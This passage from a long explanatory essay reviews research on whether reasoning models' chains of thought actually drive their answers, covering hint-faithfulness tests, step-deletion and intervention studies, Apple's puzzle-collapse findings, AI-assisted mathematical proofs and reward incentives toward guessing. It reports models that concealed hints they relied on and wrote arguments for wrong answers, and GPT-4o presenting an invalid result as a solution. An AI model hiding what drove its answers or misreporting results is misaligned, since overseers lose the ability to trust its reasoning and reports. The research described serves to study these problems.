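The difference between the two kinds of training is large, but the claim that training teaches models "when" to reason is somewhat too strong. Very small models, which had little to recover, raise the 76 percent average a good deal. The smallest gained only 9 points on MATH-500 from its training. For the 7- and 32-billion-weight models, steering did not recover 40 to 51 percent of the gap on the two harder tests. The remainder might reflect new methods or a failure of the steering. The vectors also aren't purely a product of the base model. Venhoff and colleagues trained them to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens,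 so they may contain some of what that model learned.

Even if the slogan were exactly right, the training would not be trivial. A student who can check a sum but never does so at the right time still has something important to learn. The failure of Zhang and colleagues' rules shows that a model gains little from a habit it uses at the wrong times.

### What extra tokens can add

None of this shows that the finished text determines the answer. The theory of what transformers can compute gives a reason to think it could, and distinguishes two ways that extra tokens help. A token that the model writes can make the computation deeper by carrying a result forward, as in the example of the five cards. A blank token, such as a dot that the software adds to the prompt, gives the network one more position at which to compute but carries no result. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity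 of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes this as making the computation "wider".

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows how much blank tokens can add. If their number can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by shallow circuits whose gates can take majority votes. Following five cards through a long series of swaps is probably outside TC⁰, as computer scientists widely conjecture but have not proved. The results of Li and colleagues imply that a transformer can do this task if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the number of swaps. A handful of written tokens brings little of this benefit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows that if the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of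 the input's length, the model can solve only problems that need very little memory, a class relatively close to TC⁰.

A model has to learn to use blank tokens. *Pause Tokens* describes an experiment in which a model improved after pretraining with up to 50 pause tokens before its answers. In another, researchers replaced a model's reasoning text with dots when it answered, and its performance fell. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* mentions a 2024 New York University paper in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought.

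The theory doesn't require useful tokens to be readable. A model could record the order of the cards equally well in a private code. Some researchers have deliberately dropped ordinary language. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason in special tokens that don't correspond to human words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses designs that add computational steps inside the network, for example by running the text through the same layers several times.

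A chain of thought can therefore be a poor account of an answer in three ways. It is unfaithful if it misstates what determined the answer, as when a model takes the final order of the cards from a note in the prompt and then writes out a plausible series of swaps. It is unnecessary if the model would have given the same answer without it. It is needed but unreadable if the answer depends on the tokens but a reader can't tell how, as with the private code. A test for one of these problems is weak evidence about the others, because unnecessary text may be accurate, and text that omits a hint the model used may still contain real calculation.

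### Hints that the text leaves out

Anthropic tested the faithfulness of chains of thought in April 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

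Anthropic expected reinforcement learning on harder problems to make a model mention the hints more often, because a model that relies more on its written reasoning should have more reason to include what matters. The training did increase the share of answers that mentioned the hint, but only up to 28 percent on one set of exam questions and 20 percent on another. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for giving wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to give those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned using the hints in less than 2 percent of cases. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer.

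These are clear cases of unfaithful text, and they show that rewarding final answers does little to correct it. They are much weaker evidence that models don't need their chains of thought for difficult problems. Following a hint takes hardly any computation, and the model can use the hint directly from the prompt when it writes the answer. Anthropic noted that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

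### Steps with little effect on the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tried to measure how much each step contributes to the answer. They cut off a model's chain of thought right after the step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded how much probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with its full reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in the step and measured again. They made this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

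Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 90 to 80 percent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40 to 10 percent when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, the share of decorative steps ranged from nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B to nearly 60 percent for Qwen3.6-35B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks that the model did not seem to use.

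The score has a serious weakness as a measure of whether a step was needed, because the model has to answer immediately. For example, the model that follows five cards through two hundred swaps writes down their order after each one. If Zhao and colleagues interrupt it after swap 150, it probably can't yet work out the final order, so it will give the correct order a probability of around 1 in 120 whether or not line 150 is right. Line 150 would score close to zero and count as decorative, although every later line depends on it. Real mathematics problems are usually less sequential, but the same effect may partly explain the finding that later steps tend to score higher.

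Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps and asked the model to answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. This doesn't solve the problem either, because once the model has written the order after swap 200, someone could delete most of the earlier lines without changing the answer, even though the model needed those lines to work out that order.

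A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own chains of thought after deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Its answers to MATH problems then shrank from an average of 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88 percent. (The paper reports a 66 percent reduction, but its figures give a third.) The model reached the answers without the missing text, so a fair amount of its original working was unnecessary, at least on problems of this difficulty.

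### Training that leaves the reasoning idle

The 2026 study by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, follows what happens to the text during reinforcement learning. It uses two measures:

- Causal importance compares the probability of the model's answer after the full chain of thought with its probability after every shorter part of the chain. If the model already gives the answer 95 percent probability before it starts reasoning and never departs from that figure, the measure is zero.
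- Sufficiency checks whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, gives the same answer from the chain of thought alone as it gives when it also sees the question. Yu and colleagues first delete the answer itself from the text.

Causal importance suits sequential problems better than Zhao and colleagues' score. In the card example, causal importance would be high because the model could not give the right order until it had nearly finished. Text that is needed but unreadable would have high causal importance and low sufficiency, so the two measures together can also identify it.

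Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answers. Causal importance fell on 19 kinds and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 kinds, so on those the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. For example, when the model was asked to rotate or crop a grid of numbers, its answers improved during training while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

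They then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, this worked as well as training with reasoning, or slightly better. Where at least one measure was high, training with reasoning gave final accuracy 18 points higher on average. This is some of the clearest evidence on the question, because it compares the same model and the same rewards with and without reasoning. It shows that a model can improve through reinforcement learning while its reasoning has no effect on its answers, but that on other tasks the reasoning accounts for much of the improvement. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

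Whether the model's reasoning was idle depended partly on what it had learned before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight puzzles on which both measures were near zero and showed the model some worked explanations from a stronger model before starting reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. With enough examples, final accuracy also rose, from around 30 percent to between 50 and 63 percent. Written steps could evidently help the model on these puzzles, but it did not learn to use them from rewards alone. Similarly, Llama did not learn useful ways of searching in Countdown until Gandhi and colleagues gave it examples.

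Yu and colleagues also added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Both measures rose, but accuracy stayed about the same. So making a model depend more on its reasoning text doesn't by itself make it better at the task. These experiments used small models on short puzzles. On tasks with more steps, models should be less able to answer without using the reasoning.

### Recovering from inserted errors

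If a model uses its reasoning, a mistake in the text should either spoil the answer or prompt a correction. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine openly available reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took 600 competition problems that all the models had solved, stopped each model partway through its own chain of thought and changed the text. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step from another model, some were noise, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and some were meant to mislead, such as a false mathematical statement. The model then continued from the altered text eight times.

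In most cases the models recovered almost completely. In a problem about finding a two-digit number, von Recum and colleagues inserted a false rule about multiplying such numbers by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation. When they inserted a passage about the American Civil War, the model wrote that its problem was about a number and continued solving it. The two strongest models kept their accuracy above 99 percent even after up to five successive wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning.

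These models visibly responded to the changes, which matters because a model that ignored its text would also be unaffected by mistakes in it. Sentences expressing doubt became much more common right after a disturbance and returned to their usual rate of about 15 percent within about five sentences. Inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia made the rest of the chain of thought 53 to 665 percent longer, depending on the model. This is the most direct evidence so far that reasoning models catch and correct errors, which is one of the marks of deliberate reasoning. The evidence comes from problems that the models could already solve. Most of the models had also learned by distillation, so the error correction can't be attributed to reinforcement learning in particular.

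A separate test gives a closer comparison. Models had to find the first wrong step in someone else's reasoning, but not correct it. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has one version that reasons at length and one that does not. In word sorting, the reasoning version found the error 51 percent of the time and the other version 3 percent. In logical deduction, the figures were 77 and 57 percent. The two versions did almost equally well in arithmetic and in tracking shuffled objects. Because both are finished products, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing more.

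Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, keeping its content. This should have made no difference, but accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the false or irrelevant insertions. The paraphrases had removed most of the expressions of doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, and most of them then wrote much shorter reasoning. A person who copied out their notes in neater prose would not normally become worse at spotting mistakes, but the tone of the earlier text seems to affect how much checking these models do.

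On logic puzzles, adding "Wait" straight after a disturbance improved recovery by 20 points when the disturbance was the start of an unrelated chain of thought placed early in the text, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues found that forcing "Wait" on a base model at fixed places did harm. The two results are compatible if "Wait" helps mainly when something has gone wrong and the model can identify the problem.

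On these problems, recovery from a disturbance depended much more on the model continuing the reasoning than on the text it was given. The smallest model recovered on 65 percent of problems when it continued its own reasoning and on 67 percent when it continued that of QwQ-32B, a far better model. QwQ-32B recovered on 97 percent when it continued the smallest model's reasoning.

### Traces from the wrong maze

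In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop anthropomorphizing intermediate tokens. They accept that these tokens improve performance, but they object to treating the text as a record of reasoning that a reader can interpret, including words such as "aha".

Their main experiment trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps taken by the standard search algorithm A*, and the resulting path. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step the models later wrote. They found only a loose connection between valid steps and correct paths, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

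They then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each maze came with the search steps for a different one. Accuracy stayed high when all the records were correct and when all were swapped, and dropped only when the training data mixed the two. Reinforcement learning with GRPO further raised the accuracy of a model trained on swapped records, but the steps it wrote remained almost entirely invalid. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the text rather than from its meaning.

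A search record for another maze can't contain partial results for this one in any ordinary sense, so the model must have found the path without using the record's meaning. Perhaps it used the tokens as extra room to compute, as it might use dots. The experiment shows that a transformer can benefit from training on text that looks like reasoning but isn't. It doesn't show that a large model's answers don't depend on the meaning of its own calculations. The maze models were trained on swapped records from the start, so relying on the content wouldn't have helped them, whereas von Recum and colleagues' models changed what they wrote in response to an inserted error.

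Kambhampati and colleagues found something similar in language models they trained to answer questions. Models trained on wrong steps followed by right answers did better than models trained on right steps. Gandhi and colleagues likewise found that in Countdown, priming a model with solutions that reached wrong answers worked as well as priming it with correct ones. But meaningless placeholder tokens of the same length didn't help Llama, so the examples had to show a way of searching, even if they didn't have to be right.

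They also asked people to rate different kinds of reasoning text. People rated DeepSeek-R1's long, wandering chains of thought least interpretable, even though distilling from them produced the most accurate models. This is a mild case of text that helps a model but is hard for people to follow.

### Approximate retrieval and OpenAI's reply

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He hypothesizes that the chain of thought adds words to the model's input that make a good answer more likely to come next. He compares it to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful. The position paper describes this more formally as a search for extra text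 that makes a model more likely to solve a task than the task's wording alone does, and a reasoning model has learned to write such text for itself.

The effect of "Alright" is a good example of this, since the word contains no information about any problem and still raised accuracy. The swapped mazes and the idle reasoning in Yu and colleagues' puzzles also fit the hypothesis. It less easily explains the 18-point gain from reasoning on other puzzles, or why models find a false statement in their text and replace it with the right equation. The hypothesis is also loosely stated, and if retrieval can include assembling a long series of familiar steps to suit a new problem, it is hard to say what result would count against it.

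Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, rejects this kind of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model was "reasoning like a human would", and pointed to the chain of thought behind its May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. He also said that some critical studies described a quirk of older models that has been absent since GPT-5.5, and that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why.

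Bubeck has a fair point about the models' age and size. Most of the experiments that edit or replace reasoning text use small or openly available models, because researchers need access to the text and often to the weights. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings may not apply to the newest systems. But the document Bubeck cited can't show how the reasoning text affected the answer. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help, and the company has not published its models' raw reasoning since 2024. Even with the raw text, researchers would have to change it and run the model again to show that the answer depended on it.

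Hard problems favour Bubeck's side in one respect. If a model hasn't memorised a solution that takes far more sequential steps than the network has layers, the theory of transformers implies that the tokens must carry intermediate results forward, but it doesn't show that these results are the ones a person would get from reading the words.

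## Puzzles of rising difficulty and research mathematics

A careful solver works harder on harder problems, and someone who understands a puzzle can usually solve a slightly larger version of it. Researchers test whether reasoning models do the same by giving them puzzles that grow one piece at a time while the rules stay the same. The models did poorly on the best-known such test, from June 2025. By the end of 2026, however, AI systems had settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, so the puzzle results need closer examination.

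### Apple's four puzzles

The test came from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, began with competition mathematics, giving reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts the same budget of tokens. The reasoning models had almost no advantage on MATH-500, a clear one on the 2024 AIME and a larger one on the 2025 AIME. Perhaps the newer exam required more reasoning, or perhaps the models had seen less of it in training. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which points towards the training data. Unable to separate the two explanations, the researchers switched to puzzles whose size they could control:

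- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between them and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
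- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

A program simulated every move in a model's answer, so it could find the first illegal one. It accepted any valid solution, not only the shortest. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, but neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The Claude comparison uses one model in two modes, so it mainly shows the effect of writing more. R1 and V3 share a base model, but V3 also had further training of its own, so comparing them mixes the effects of training and length.

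### Where thinking helped and where it failed

On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

The medium-sized puzzles provide the best evidence for long reasoning, because the models that reason at length kept their lead even when both kinds of model had the same total number of tokens. For example, if a long answer takes 16,000 tokens and a short one takes 1,000, the model that writes short answers gets sixteen attempts for each long one. We would expect this result from the theory of transformers, since each step in these puzzles depends on the one before. In mathematics, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up when they had enough attempts.

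The collapse on large puzzles appeared in all five reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, including two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and a distilled version of R1. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then dropped to nearly zero at a size that varied by model. Chains of thought first grew longer with puzzle size but began to shorten near the collapse, although the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. This shortening was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

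The researchers also extracted every complete solution that Claude proposed in its chain of thought. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one late. With eight or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, it hardly ever found a correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one. So Claude matched effort to difficulty and changed course successfully on medium puzzles, but not reliably on easy or hard ones.

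In one experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. This conclusion is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm specifies each move. But the algorithm for Checker Jumping is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it correctly would still have had a lot of searching to do.

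### The length of the answer

Critics replied within days that the Tower of Hanoi mostly tests how much a model can write without making a mistake. To move n disks, a player must move the top n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and move the other n − 1 back on top. The number of moves needed, T(n), is therefore 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

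Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down a move. The last column of this table assumes a model that makes one mistake in every 150 moves, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
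| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

A list of moves for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens, so no model could have passed that test. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above 12. But most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list takes only a few thousand tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

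Stopping early would explain why the models wrote less, but not why they made illegal moves. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off. Given 7 disks, the model made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It made more invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

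Accumulated error is a better explanation. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2 percent of its attempts with 8 disks, and its success rate collapsed at 9. An average of one mistake in 150 moves would produce this drop even if the model handled each step equally well in both cases. At that error rate, it would solve about 3 percent of puzzles with 9 disks, which is hard to tell from zero in 25 attempts. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) makes the same point about a much more accurate model. A model that got 99.99 percent of moves right would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44 percent of the time.

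Shojaee and colleagues answered a related objection by running R1 without randomness, so that it always chose its most likely token. Its accuracy then collapsed with one fewer disk. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model's most likely token can also be wrong, so errors can still accumulate. A better reply is that Claude tended to make its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move in both puzzles. Khan and colleagues note that the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

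### Short puzzles that the models also failed

Apple's strongest result is on River Crossing, where the solution for three pairs takes only 11 moves. A model that made one mistake in 150 moves would solve it 93 percent of the time. Most of the models failed at three pairs and above, and Claude made its first illegal move as early as the fourth crossing, though it was almost perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Models also failed at Checker Jumping at a size that takes 24 moves. Neither the token limit nor a constant error rate can explain these failures.

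Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen them in training. If so, the models were relying more on familiar solutions than on the rules in the prompt. Lawsen's explanation is instead that the puzzles require different amounts of choice. In the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves that disk alone. Other puzzles require a search. Apple replies that the search for an 11-move crossing is small. That is true, but keeping track of who is on which bank while trying alternatives is still harder than following a fixed pattern. The experiments don't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of having to search.

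Lawsen did find a serious mistake in this part of the study. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and the original paper counted every answer as a failure, including correct statements that the task was impossible. Apple's latest version leaves those sizes out. The correction doesn't affect the failures at three pairs. Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one. The latest version drops that requirement.

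### Solving the puzzles with a program

Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result is a weaker rebuttal than it appears, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model can write from memory. Apple's experiment had also already shown that knowing the algorithm didn't help the models carry it out.

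Khan and colleagues at Pfizer asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve River Crossing without tools. It failed with five pairs and sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could write and run Python, it solved the same puzzle with a search program. The researchers then gave it 20 pairs and a boat for four, too many for a simple search. When its first plan failed in a simulation, it chose another and tested that one successfully. GPT-4o, with the same tool, ran a flawed plan and presented the invalid result as a solution.

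These few sessions used two different products, so they provide little evidence about training. But o4-mini showed two of the marks of deliberate reasoning, checking its work and changing course, and this led it to the right answer on a problem far larger than any in Apple's test. The check worked because the program reported a definite failure. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they can do the work. That is a reasonable choice for their question, but it means the results describe the models working alone, not what someone could do with them.

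Within those limits, most of Apple's findings hold up. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a known procedure over a few hundred steps, failed some puzzles with very short solutions, and wrote less when the puzzles became too hard. The claim that this reveals a "fundamental" limit is much weaker. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mentions one harmless interpretation of the shorter output, that the models in some sense recognised they would not finish. Many people would also give up writing out 1,023 moves by hand, though Apple's study didn't test people.

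### Whether newer models have the problem

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong" and due to a quirk in how developers trained older models. He thought it would be interesting to revisit the results but said models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem, a claim for which the essay gives no test scores. Subbarao Kambhampati told the magazine that Apple had exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model's training has prepared it to follow. He accepts that newer models have extended this limit, though unevenly.

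These views predict different results on larger puzzles. If developers have removed a quirk, accuracy should fall only as fast as small errors accumulate, and the models should keep working until they run out of tokens. If developers have only raised the size at which models fail, accuracy should collapse again at some larger size, and that size should be smaller for puzzles that are rare in the training data. Success with ten disks would fit both views, so a useful rerun would include unfamiliar puzzles and sizes well beyond those Apple tested.

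### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also pass a reasoning test without the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this with analogy-like visual puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. According to Quanta Magazine, reasoning models scored very well on a carefully designed set of these puzzles, but by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

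Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape and delete the rest, and in every example the largest shape also has the most coloured squares in the top row. A solver that counts squares in the top row gets full marks on these examples, then fails on the first puzzle where the largest shape is at the bottom. The score can't show which rule the solver used, so researchers have to ask for the rule or build puzzles on which the two rules give different answers.

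Rewards for right answers have the same weakness, so reinforcement learning can strengthen such a shortcut as readily as the intended rule. Mitchell told the magazine that people need a model to be right "for the right reason" before they can trust it.

### Three results in research mathematics

Shortcuts are a much less plausible explanation for new proofs. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more, and conjectured that no arrangement could beat n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture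 by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, using tools from algebraic number theory that specialists knew but had not expected to matter here. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The tools already existed, which could support the view that these models do approximate retrieval, but choosing them for a problem in plane geometry is a large part of what mathematicians mean by an idea.

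Of the three results, this is the most informative about reasoning models themselves. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no surrounding software to search through proof strategies. Bubeck also denied that the model had relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. But OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the announcement concerns one that it solved.

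The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was harder to prove and involved more human help. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by Claude that still made progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step.

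*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows what an expert, a model and a proof checker can do together, but leaves open how much of that the model could have done alone.

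On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces can match continuously, as if both were made of rubber, but not smoothly, because a smooth match also allows no creases or corners. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, and the model constructed exceptions. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, describes two proofs. One follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop as a research mathematician, and the other, which uses objects called monopoles, has a complete Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof covers one exceptional sphere, while the papers construct infinitely many.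 Like the unit distance proof, this result combines established tools to do something that specialists had not managed.

### Why a proof is a different kind of test

The three results show that AI systems can complete long, correct arguments on previously unsolved problems. A model that always failed after a few dozen dependent steps could not have produced those arguments, so the collapse Apple reported can't be a general limit on systems built around language models.

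But Apple's score was an average over 25 attempts, with nothing to catch mistakes, whereas one correct proof is enough to solve a mathematical problem, as with pass@k. A model that proves a theorem in 1 percent of its attempts will probably succeed at least once in 100, but the same success rate on Apple's test would look like a collapse.

Checking along the way also stops errors from accumulating. Even if a writer made only one mistake in every ten million lines, a library as long as Alpöge's would have a more than 80% chance of containing a mistake. Lean rejects a faulty step, so the author can redo it and keep the rest. With such a check, a model that gets each step right only half the time needs two attempts per step on average, and can still finish a very long argument. Without such a check, the same model would almost never get past the first ten moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

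None of the proofs shows how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result doesn't compare the model with its base model, and the Riemann proof came from Alpöge's guidance and Lean as well as the model's training. The proofs are also weak evidence that models can do easy tasks of an unfamiliar kind. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move puzzle almost every time and fail one with 11 moves, so how hard a task is for people was already a poor guide to how hard it is for models.

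## Whether reasoning training reduces hallucination

Studies have found both increases and decreases in hallucination after reasoning training. The result seems to depend on what other training a model receives and on what the researchers count as a hallucination. Many people expect reasoning models to hallucinate less, because a model that writes out its steps has a chance to check them. But a proof checker can reject a false step in a proof, while a model that answers a factual question from memory usually has nothing to check its answer against. The usual training reward is also a reason to expect more hallucination, because it never favours admitting ignorance.

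### How written steps could help

Some facts take several steps to reach. For example, TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, includes a question about which country the Malaysian town of Limbang divides into two parts. A model that can't answer at once may still recall that Limbang is on Borneo, that Malaysia, Indonesia and Brunei share the island, and that Brunei is in two pieces. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, suggest that long reasoning can help by letting a model write out its stored knowledge. Written steps can also expose a contradiction, such as an author who died in 1950 but wrote a novel in 1962.

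Neither benefit applies to an isolated fact that the model never learned, such as a stranger's date of birth. In that case, the best it can do is detect its uncertainty and report it.

### Why the reward favours guessing

RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model doesn't know a date but has a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is the better policy, as it would be with any chance above zero.

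When only correct answers are rewarded, GRPO can make a model less likely to answer "I don't know", because it scores each output against others for the same question. Suppose seven of eight outputs are guesses and the other is "I don't know". If one guess is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the six wrong guesses and "I don't know" each get −0.38. If every guess is wrong, all eight outputs get zero. This reward therefore never directly makes "I don't know" more likely, and it makes it less likely whenever a guess is right. If each guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, at least one of the seven will be right about 52 percent of the time.

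A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Confidence above which guessing pays | Average reward for a guess with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.10 |
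| 1/9 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 |

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same group of eight outputs gives +2.33 to the right guess, −0.54 to each wrong one and +0.90 to "I don't know". A group with no right answers, which previously provided no training signal, now also reinforces "I don't know". A developer can get the same effect without a penalty by giving partial reward for declining. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, for example, guessing scores higher on average only when the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

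The penalty works well only if the model's confidence matches its chance of being right, a property called calibration. A model that is 90 percent confident in answers that are right only 30 percent of the time will keep guessing when it should decline. The model must also sometimes say "I don't know" during training, because GRPO can't reinforce a reply that never appears.

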